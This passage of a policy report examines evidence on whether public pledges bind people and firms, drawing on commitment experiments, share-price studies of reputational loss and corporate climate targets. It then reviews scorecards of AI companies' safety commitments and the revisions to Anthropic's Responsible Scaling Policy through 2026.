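Exley and Naecker (2017), in *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*, did separate the two, using free workshops at Stanford University. Students who signed up could earn a $15 gift card by attending. Some could choose in advance how much of the $15 to give up if they stayed away, a small version of tying hands. The choice was private for one group, while for another the workshop organiser, who knew most of the students, would see each student's choice by name. The organiser would see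 who attended in every case, so these two groups differed only in whether the pledge was public.

In the public group, 65 per cent of students put some money at stake, compared with 41 per cent in the private group, and the average amount was $8.87 rather than $5.17. Attendance was 58 per cent in the public group, 52 per cent in the private group and 55 per cent in a control group that got the $15 regardless. Publicity made students more willing to pledge but had no clear effect on whether they attended. Exley and Naecker suggest that busy students may have wanted to show the organiser that they valued the workshop in case they couldn't come. With about 30 students in each of the two main groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on attendance.

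If companies are at all like these students, a long list of signatories at a public event is weak evidence that any of them will comply, because some will have signed to look good in front of others or to avoid looking bad by refusing.

Pledges that take no effort seem even weaker. Chou, Hsu and Hernon (2020), in *From slacktivism to activism*, invited 93 students to sign an online pledge supporting behavioural research, and all of them did. The students could then help by suggesting how the university could recruit participants, but 54 per cent suggested nothing. Those who had signed their name with the cursor offered 1.8 suggestions on average, compared with 1.0 for those who had typed their initials and 0.8 for those who had clicked a "Like" button. Chou and colleagues also cite a charity's online campaign that drew likes or shares from almost 6.4 million people and donations from 30.

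There is more evidence on honesty oaths. *Committed Dishonesty*, by Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues, pooled experiments in which people could cheat, for instance by misreporting the roll of a die. In an early version, which covered 91 articles and 40,972 participants, oaths and pledges raised honesty by 0.27 standard deviations. The version published in 2024 covered 121 articles and found the same figure. The effect is small, since a randomly chosen person who had taken an oath would be more honest than a randomly chosen person who had not about 58 per cent of the time. The early version also found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

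In a famous 2012 paper, since retracted, Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Part of the evidence came from more than 13,000 car-insurance policies. The same researchers, with others, failed to reproduce the effect in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. Everyone in the insurance study signed at either the top or the bottom, so the retraction removes the case for moving the signature but leaves open whether signing itself makes people more honest.

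### From persons to organisations

A person who pledges to eat less also decides what to eat. In a company, policy staff may draft a pledge and the chief executive may announce it, but a product team with a deadline may decide two years later whether a release complies. The pressure to be consistent acts on whoever made the statement, and that person may have no part in the later decision.

Vanberg's switched players are the closest these experiments come to a new executive who inherits a predecessor's promise. They cooperated no more with someone who had received a promise from another person than with someone who had received none. In Rome, however, inherited promises raised cooperation from 59 to 70 per cent. Real successors probably feel more obliged than either group, because they speak for the company that made the promise, whereas the players had no connection with the stranger whose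 promise they read.

Colleagues can also make it harder to stand by a pledge. Deutsch and Gerard told some of their students that they were working as a team, and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. Following the majority into an error could only hurt the team's chances. Yet these students, who answered anonymously, made 12.5 errors on average, more than twice as many as students who answered anonymously without a team. Seven of the 15 volunteered that they had felt an obligation to the others. None of them had written their answers down first, so the experiment didn't test whether a prior commitment would have protected them. Employees who own shares in their company and have worked together for years presumably feel a stronger obligation than students who had just met.

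Research on cheating supports the same conclusion. Oaths made people more honest, but commitment to other people or to a group made them less honest, by 0.22 standard deviations in the early version of the meta-analysis and 0.17 in the published one. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that people in a group can pass responsibility to one another. They think this kind of loyalty played a part in the frauds at Enron and Volkswagen. An engineer who has signed a safety pledge and is devoted to the team may feel both effects. If the effects simply added up, loyalty to the team would cancel well over half of the pledge's effect.

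The antibiotic posters suggest how a company might do better. The doctors who signed them wrote the prescriptions themselves, their photographs hung where they worked, and they faced the decision every day. A company could similarly require the executive who approves releases to sign the pledge by name, and ask each successor to sign it again. It could also make that executive explain each decision to somebody competent and powerful enough to object, because an audience's competence and power both affect how strongly people respond to it.

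A pledge of effort may also keep more of its effect than a pledge of restraint when an organisation makes it instead of a person. A safety framework might lead staff to finish safeguards sooner even if it would never stop a release, much as a weight-loss contract might help people who already want to lose weight. Restraint is harder because the company must give up something that many of its people want. No experiment has randomly assigned companies to make such a pledge. If none of a company's decision-makers feels bound by the pledge, its strength depends entirely on how customers, investors and officials outside the company would react if it were broken.

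## What happens to firms that break their word

Economists use changes in a firm's share price after bad news to estimate how much the firm loses when outsiders stop trusting it. Most of this research covers fraud and other rule-breaking, because regulators announce such cases on a known date. Corporate climate targets are closer to AI safety pledges, since firms adopt them voluntarily and announce them in public. Researchers have struggled to find any penalty for missing these targets.

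### Reading a reputation from a share price

The usual method is the event study. Researchers use about a year of past prices to estimate how a firm's shares normally move with the market. If the market returns *M* on a given day, they expect the shares to return α + β*M*, where β is how strongly the shares follow the market and α is the return expected when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one, and researchers attribute it to news about the firm itself.

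Suppose a bank is worth £10 billion, its β is 1.2 and its α is zero. A regulator announces that the bank cheated its customers. Over the three days around the announcement, the market rises by 1 per cent and the bank's shares fall by 2.8 per cent. They should have risen by 1.2 per cent, so the abnormal return is −4 per cent, a loss of £400 million. The bank has to pay a £30 million fine and £70 million in compensation. Economists call the remaining £300 million the reputational loss and read it as investors' estimate of what the bank will lose because customers leave and lenders and suppliers demand better terms. This is roughly the reputational bond in Klein and Leffler's model.

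The remainder is an estimate of lost trust, but it also includes the effect of anything else investors learn from the news, such as that the managers are incompetent.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied the 585 firms that American authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, the firms lost 38 per cent of their market value when the news came out. About a quarter of that loss was a correction to share prices that the false accounts had inflated, 9 per cent came from fines and lawsuits, and the remaining two thirds came from damage to the firms' reputations. For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus about $3.08, of which $0.36 was for legal penalties and $2.71 for reputation.

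As Klein and Leffler's model predicts, the reputational loss was larger for firms that relied more on implicit contracts, meaning understandings with customers and suppliers that no court would enforce. But the sample contains only firms that got caught. Karpoff and colleagues estimate the chance of getting caught at 40 to 80 per cent, based on the number of cases compared with the number of firms that corrected their accounts, and they call this estimate very rough. Even at 40 per cent, a firm would expect to lose about $1.08 in reputation for every dollar of false value.

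Polluters seem to lose far less. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that when firms broke environmental laws, their market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties, which suggests little or no reputational loss. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and, in more recent data, found smaller falls in share price and again no significant reputational loss.

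### Who was harmed

One explanation for the difference is that victims of fraud do business with the firm and victims of pollution mostly don't. An investor who has been lied to can demand a higher return next time, but someone who lives downstream of a chemical plant has no purchases to withhold. Fraud and pollution differ in many other ways, so a better test would compare victims who do business with the firm to victims who don't, under the same regulator.

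In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied how share prices reacted when British financial regulators announced misconduct by firms. Between 2001 and early 2011, the regulators normally said nothing about an investigation until it was over, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together, so investors learned everything at once. They started with 341 cases and kept 40, after removing those that involved individuals or unlisted firms, those where the news had leaked, and those where something else might have moved the price.

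In 26 of the 40 cases the firm had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by mis-selling financial products or announcing important news late. In the other 14 it had harmed outsiders, for example through weak controls on money laundering or by manipulating the price of another company's shares.

| Average, as a share of the firm's market value | Harmed customers or investors | Harmed outsiders |
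|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | none |
| Change left over for reputation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was 1.41 per cent of the firm's value, about nine times the average fine. All of it came from cases where the victims were customers or investors. Firms that harmed outsiders received larger fines on average, but their shares did not fall. The small gains in the right-hand column are not statistically significant. Armour and colleagues also checked whether the losses just reflected profits that firms would have to give up once they stopped misbehaving, and found no sign of this.

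With only fourteen cases, the estimate for outsiders is imprecise enough that a true fall of about 2 per cent would also fit the data. When Armour and colleagues put 40 less reliable cases back into the sample, the fall for the customer and investor group shrank to 1.32 per cent, while the figure for outsiders stayed close to zero. The size of the penalty is therefore uncertain, but the pattern matches the results for fraud and pollution. In a column for VoxEU, the three researchers conclude that fines should be much greater when the victims are outsiders, because the market does not punish those firms.

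This is a problem for AI safety promises, because most of the people they protect are outsiders. If a company releases a model without the safeguards it promised against biological weapons, many of the potential victims will never have used the product, while its customers get a better model sooner. Investors evidently didn't expect a bank's customers to treat a fine for weak controls on money laundering as a sign that the bank might break its word to them, and an AI company's customers may not draw that conclusion from a broken safety promise either. A company probably has much more reputation to lose by breaking a promise about how it handles customers' own data.

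None of these studies measures an audience cost in the strict sense. A bank that mis-sells pensions would lose customers even if it had never promised to treat them fairly, and nobody has compared a bank that broke such a promise with an otherwise identical bank that never made one.

### A reputation earned in a downturn

The reputational bond can also reward firms that behave well, and some of the best evidence comes from foreign firms that list their shares in the United States. According to one theory, legal bonding, such a firm makes itself trustworthy by submitting to American law. An owner in a country with weak courts might otherwise be free to take money out of the firm at the expense of other shareholders.

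Jordan Siegel tested the theory in *Can Foreign Firms Bond Themselves Effectively by Renting U.S. Securities Laws?* (2005) and found that neither the American regulator nor small shareholders had effectively enforced the law against these firms. According to *What Makes the Bonding Stick* (Licht, Poliquin and colleagues, 2015), his fieldwork showed that almost all the lawsuits that went ahead were settled. Shareholders often received only what the insurance covered, and the insiders responsible rarely paid anything themselves.

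In Mexico, some insiders took advantage of this and got away with it. But firms that had listed in the United States and kept a clean reputation through an economic downturn later had privileged access to long-term outside finance. This is called reputational bonding. The downturn probably matters because owners are most tempted to take money from their firms when they are short of it, so honest behaviour reveals more about them then than in a boom. The firms that stayed clean may also have been better run in other ways, which lenders would have liked regardless.

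Licht and colleagues used a surprise from the Supreme Court to test legal bonding more directly. Until 2010, investors who bought a US-listed foreign firm's shares on its home market could still join an American fraud lawsuit against it. At a hearing on 29 March 2010, the justices signalled that they would end this. About 57 per cent of trading in these shares took place outside the United States, so many investors were about to lose the right to sue. If they had valued that right, share prices should have fallen. Instead, prices rose or did not change significantly, and investors didn't move their trading to the United States to keep the right.

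This counts against the idea that the threat of a lawsuit kept these firms honest, but it doesn't prove that reputation did. Shareholders may have welcomed the end of lawsuits that cost their companies more than they recovered. Enforcement by home countries may also have done much to keep the firms honest.

Siegel's result suggests that people learn most from an AI company's promise when the company keeps it even though doing so is expensive. A company that delays a profitable release because its safeguards are unfinished might earn trust that a policy document could not. But the lenders and investors who rewarded the Mexican firms had their own money at risk. An AI company would need someone with a comparable stake in its caution, such as an insurer, or a government that buys its models and would have to deal with the consequences of an accident.

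### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

Corporate climate targets allow a test that fraud cases can't provide, because the firm makes a specific public promise that no law requires, and nearly everyone who would benefit is outside the firm. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020, using the firms' own reports to CDP, a non-profit that collects climate disclosures. The targets ran for more than three years and called for an average cut of about 24 per cent.

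| What happened to the target | Firms | Firms with a press release on the outcome | Firms with news coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the firm stopped reporting on it without having met it, but kept reporting to CDP. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year. The airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

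Some firms dropped a target because they had replaced it with a more ambitious one, so not every disappearance was a retreat. But Jiang and colleagues calculated from disclosed emissions that 63 per cent of firms whose disappeared targets set an absolute limit would have missed them. The pandemic wasn't the main cause, since only 15 per cent of the disappearances happened in 2020. In the energy industry, just two firms openly missed a target, while about 39 per cent had a target that disappeared.

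Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "failed" or "missed".

The researchers then looked for penalties by measuring abnormal returns and trading volume around the release of CDP data, sustainability reports and news articles. They also checked whether firms that missed their targets later faced more environmental proposals from shareholders, a more negative tone in the media or lower environmental ratings than firms that met theirs. They found no significant penalty on any of these measures, even after allowing for the possibility that investors had known earlier, that the targets were too ambitious, that the pandemic was a fair excuse, or that emissions hardly mattered in some industries. The one exception was MSCI, a rating agency, which gave lower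 environmental scores to firms that had missed easy targets.

Firms did benefit from announcing the targets. Media tone and environmental ratings improved afterwards, though share prices did not react significantly. News outlets covered the announcements of 89 firms but the outcomes of only 51. A firm could therefore be praised for announcing a target and later drop it quietly, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a possible "free lunch".

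The three firms whose failures did reach the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and the headlines mentioned the failure for the first two. From the day before the article to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz had an abnormal return of −5.8 per cent and FedEx −4.2 per cent. Shareholders submitted environmental proposals to both firms the following year. These cases suggest that a broken promise may hurt a firm once people hear about it, but two cases are very weak evidence, and other news could easily have moved the shares over that many days.

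All three firms had admitted the failure in their own reports, which seems to be how journalists found out. Candid firms were therefore the most likely to face a penalty. AI companies may face the same incentive against candor. A company that publishes a precise capability threshold and reports honestly on whether it met its safeguards gives critics more to quote than a company with a vague policy does.

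Disclosure rules alone may not stop firms from quietly dropping their targets. Targets disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure, perhaps because failing openly did firms more harm there and they preferred to say nothing. Targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and among firms whose emissions received more media coverage. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that someone has to keep track of the promise itself.

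The selection problem from the crisis records applies here too. The firms with the most to lose from missing a target may be among the 633 that met theirs, so the lack of a penalty for the 88 that openly missed theirs doesn't prove that the targets never bound anyone. With only 88 such cases, a small penalty could also have gone undetected. Still, fear of a public reaction seems unlikely to have motivated many firms, since the public heard about only three of the failures.

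### Newer evidence on climate pledges

Later research by the same team gives a somewhat better picture of what pledges do. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) identified 2,417 announcements of emissions targets and found that share prices tended to fall in response. Prices fell more when the firm's disclosures made the target more credible, and firms with larger falls later cut their emissions more. The earlier article found no significant price reaction, but its test covered only 90 firms.

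Investors thus seem able to tell serious pledges from empty ones, and they expect the serious ones to cost money. This doesn't show that the pledge caused the cuts. A firm that already planned to close its coal plants might announce a target because of the plan, and investors would then be reacting to the plan. Jiang and colleagues offer two reasons why firms make and keep such pledges despite the fall in share price. The benefits may come later, when climate regulation arrives, and some managers' pay depends on environmental goals. That pay gives a manager a reason to keep the promise even if nobody outside the firm is watching.

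NewClimate Institute, a climate policy think tank, argues that companies get recognition for ambitious-sounding targets that are full of loopholes, with little scrutiny of whether they deliver. If so, we would expect less serious firms to join in over time. Jiang and colleagues found that firms that set their targets later tended to have worse environmental performance, and suggest that these firms had noticed the lack of accountability. But the pattern could also have a more innocent explanation, since the cleanest firms usually set targets first and any growth in the number of pledges would bring in dirtier ones.

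### What a share price leaves out

An event study needs a share price, so researchers have to leave out private firms, as Armour and colleagues did. Anthropic and OpenAI were both private when they made their first safety commitments, so they had no share price to study. Google and Microsoft have one, but they are so large that the effect of a broken safety promise on it would be hard to detect. For a company worth $3 trillion, losing $1 billion of future business would lower the share price by about 0.03 per cent, far less than it moves on an ordinary day.

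The share price also combines what the company loses by breaking a promise with what it gains. Suppose an early release adds 3 per cent to a developer's value through extra sales, and the broken promise takes away 2 per cent through lost trust. The shares rise by 1 per cent. The promise made the release less profitable, but an event study would show no loss unless the researchers could estimate the extra sales separately. If investors never believed the promise, the price will barely move when the company breaks it, because they had already allowed for the breach.

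Employees' reactions are even harder to see. A safety researcher who resigns in protest may make the news, but an engineer who turns down a job offer because of a broken promise usually won't. Investors can factor such losses into the share price only if they know about them and understand how much they matter. In an industry where a few specialists are very hard to replace, losing some of them could do more damage than losing many customers.

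Other costs take too long to appear in a three-day window. A hospital may wait until its contract ends to change suppliers, and a legislature that has stopped trusting voluntary promises may need years to pass a law. Investors might foresee some of this on the day of the breach, but they would have to guess how one company's conduct will affect rules for the whole industry. If the same rules also apply to its competitors, the company that broke its word will bear only part of the cost.

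## Scorecards of AI companies' safety promises

Outsiders can check whether AI companies keep their safety promises, even though it is hard to tell from share prices what the companies lose by breaking them. Academics and campaign groups have checked whether companies kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and in their own safety frameworks.

### What the White House got

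In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to reward outsiders who reported flaws, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

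*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of the eight commitments. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 52 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

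A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described. News reports and leaks did not count. If the researchers found no document, the company got zero, so a zero could mean that it had broken its promise or had kept it without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that the promises were public and prominent, and that the companies say they support transparency.

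Under this rule, a company that says nothing about whether it kept a promise gets the same score as one that broke it. A company that cares about its score therefore gains nothing by hiding a broken promise, unlike the firms that quietly dropped their climate targets.

A zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some commitments than for others. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. (A table in the longer version of the paper gives one of the 11, Palantir, full marks, which would raise the average to 23 per cent.) But a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in detail. Eight companies also got zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is harder to excuse because a reward can't attract reports if nobody has heard of it.

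Some high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that made no such models passed automatically. Other promises were too vague to score with confidence. Meta, for example, got the point for "protecting children" because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

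The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises better fit what the first group was already doing. If so, a high score doesn't show that the promise bound anyone, since a company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same point as one that tested them only because it had promised to.

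The audience for the commitments also changed. President Biden, whose staff had negotiated them, left office three weeks after the cut-off date for evidence. The next administration did not cancel the commitments, but it had less reason to object if a company ignored a promise made to its predecessor.

### The Seoul deadline

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made promises that were closer to red lines. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The deadline for publishing was 10 February 2025, which made a failure to publish easy to spot.

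The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported nine days after the deadline that ten of the 16 companies had missed at least one part of the promise, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B−. Even companies that had published a framework, such as OpenAI and Microsoft, had set vague thresholds.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later counted twelve companies that had published frameworks, including Meta and xAI, and six that had promised to but had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The two lists include some companies that were not among the original 16 and omit two that were, IBM and Samsung. In June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework, according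 to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Some companies that missed the deadline were slow, while others seem to have let the promise lapse. We can't tell whether criticism sped up the slow ones. They may already have been working on a framework, or preparing for the laws that now require one.

### Wording that weakened

Publishing a framework satisfies only part of the Seoul promise, because a company can publish one that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Phrases like "may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

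That is a severe standard for such a young industry, and the researchers call it aspirational. But they also calculated that a company which copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Most of the frameworks could therefore be much stronger without any company inventing anything new. (SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 per cent.)

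The study, first released in December 2025 and later revised, also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released its model Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, did not include those thresholds.

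The order of events looks bad for xAI, but it doesn't prove a motive. The company had called the document a draft, and it may have concluded that the tests were poor measures of danger. Stelling and colleagues point out that a list of changes, with reasons, would help outsiders tell whether a company was correcting a mistake or weakening its commitments.

They also found that several companies judge their own risks relative to their competitors'. One company's lower standard can then justify a second company's, which can justify a third's, and all three can say they followed their frameworks.

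### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, from safety tests to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

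Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, although the text of the index gives OpenAI a C+. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index also reports that the top four companies had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The evidence is mainly passages from earlier and later versions of each company's framework.

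| Company | Earlier pledge | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause whenever its models outgrow its safety procedures | Delay only under conditions that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | Deploy only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | Halt development at "critical" until safeguards are ready, but possibly adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
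| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold | A hold is one possible response; later versions contain no such commitment |
| Meta | Stop development at "critical" and withhold release at "high" | Continue with mitigations at both levels |

The evidence is clearest for Google DeepMind. In the first version of its framework, the company said it "would put on hold further deployment or development". In the second, it said its response "may involve" doing so, and it dropped the commitment from version 3.0 onwards. Meta's change, in April 2026, is almost as clear, although in the same revision the company added loss of control over AI to the dangers it promises to assess.

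The case against OpenAI is weaker. The earlier passage is about releasing a model and the later one is mostly about developing it, so they are not directly comparable. The later version also still provides for a halt. The exception for a rival's behaviour stands out. To use it, OpenAI would have to say so publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm had not increased, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Those conditions would at least make it hard for OpenAI to hide a retreat.

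Anthropic defended its change by arguing that the danger depends on what several developers do, and that strict measures by one company alone could be counterproductive. The reviewers rejected this kind of reasoning and said that a pledge to pause should hold whatever competitors do.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports developing it. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that position, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The comparison of pledges is less open to the objection of bias, because anyone can read both versions.

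The companies could supply their own evidence through a 35-question survey, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Anthropic, for example, reported that it had fully implemented most of the safeguards in its framework. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify such claims.

### A low grade is not yet a penalty

These grades don't measure what the companies lost by retreating. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B−. Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ in the edition that recorded that it had dropped its promise to stop. DeepSeek got an F, though it had not signed the Seoul commitments and had no framework to weaken.

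This makes sense if the aim is to grade how carefully a company behaves now, since a weakened framework may still be better than none. But the grades can't reveal an audience cost, because they don't separate the penalty for a broken promise from the mark for weak practices. The index gives companies more reason to publish a framework than to keep the demanding parts in it.

Scorecards probably help most by making it easier to notice when a company retreats from a promise. Few customers would compare three editions of Google DeepMind's framework, but they can understand a sentence saying that the promise to pause has disappeared. News outlets also spread the findings. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), from the American public radio station WBUR, told a general audience that the four companies were "moving the goalposts".

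Scorecards can also help an audience decide whether a change counts as a breach, but they don't always agree. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, and they note that another tracker, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The scores differ because Stelling and colleagues assessed only the commitments in each company's framework, while AI Lab Watch also considered things like safety research. A company that does poorly on one scorecard can therefore cite another that gave it a better result.

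A scorecard can raise the expected penalty for breaking a promise and still not prevent the breach. In the earlier example, releasing a model too soon was worth $50 million to the company, and the expected penalty was $20 million. If a scorecard raises the chance that people notice the breach from 80 to 100 per cent, the expected penalty rises to $25 million. If it also raises the chance that they call it a breach from 50 to 90 per cent, the expected penalty rises to $45 million, and the company still releases the model. To change the company's decision, more people would have to mind the breach, or more of them would need a way to act on it.

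None of these scorecards is designed to measure whether a company lost customers, staff, investment or political standing because of a low score. The closest evidence comes from the Corporate Accountability Index, an older ranking of technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the index, based on internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. The study found that the ranking gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information that strengthened their movements. A scorecard can therefore help people who already care about an issue put pressure on companies, but this doesn't show that the companies lost anything.

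Stelling and colleagues also cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Both matter a great deal to AI developers. A company's grade might well sway an engineer choosing between two similar job offers, but to detect this effect, researchers would need to track job offers and resignations before and after a scorecard is published.

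Companies can also respond by giving the graders less information. xAI answered the institute's survey for the previous edition but not for the 2026 one, in which it fell from fourth place to seventh. Its reasons are unknown, and the missing answers may have lowered its grade. But a company that expects to fail either way has little to lose by not answering.

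## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has left a fuller record than any other company that has loosened a pledge to pause. It has published each version of its policy, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, has explained his reasons at length and argued with critics about them.

### The first two versions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 applied to the models of the time and level 3 to more dangerous ones, while Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined. The company promised to pause training or delay the release of new models whenever it could not meet the safeguards required for their level.

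Anthropic could loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. A commercial rival with weak safeguards would very likely not have qualified.

Some people thought Anthropic had promised even more. In March 2023 it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had held back its first Claude model in 2022. Critics say that early investors came to believe the company would never push the frontier forward. Many employees denied that anyone had promised this, and pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the company's real commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive, now argues that Anthropic should lead because it can then do more to pull other companies towards safer practices,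 though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

Version 2, in October 2024, kept the commitment to pause but widened the exception so that a competitor's behaviour could release Anthropic from its pledge. If another developer was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic could lower its own requirements, since it would be adding little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the American government to regulate. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

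In its public log of updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it fell short of the first version in a few ways, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. It also made smaller changes in later versions. Version 2 allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2 no longer required level 3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers level 3 addressed did not depend much on theft by insiders. That may be right, but the change made the requirement easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first switched on its level 3 safeguards.

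### What version 3.0 dropped and added

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

| Part of the policy | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
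| Pausing | Whenever the required safeguards are not ready | Only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Level 3 safeguards | Required | Kept, with a promise to maintain or improve them |
| Safeguards for the most capable models | Required, but largely undefined | Strictest ones recommended for the whole industry |
| Goals for future safety work | Set by the required safeguards | A published Frontier Safety Roadmap, on which Anthropic grades itself |
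| Risk assessment | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The two sets of measures can differ widely, as they do for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong case that even teams backed by powerful states could not steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic plans to research better security, keep records of all its critical development work and search them for problems, test its models' behaviour, and publish what it finds. It could complete all of these substantial tasks and still not meet the standard it recommends.

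Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match their safeguards before going ahead. Anthropic loses least by waiting in these situations. The promise does not cover a situation where a reckless rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic would be most tempted to hurry.

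Under the new policy, if Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because other companies' models are already dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the Risk Report. Staff can still report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public.

Anthropic released four more versions by July. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic remained free to pause in other situations. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In version 3.0, a model reached this threshold by giving significant help to a moderately resourced team with expert support, but now the model must be able to stand in for scarce specialists, which looks like a higher bar. Anthropic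 said the change was meant to track the danger better.

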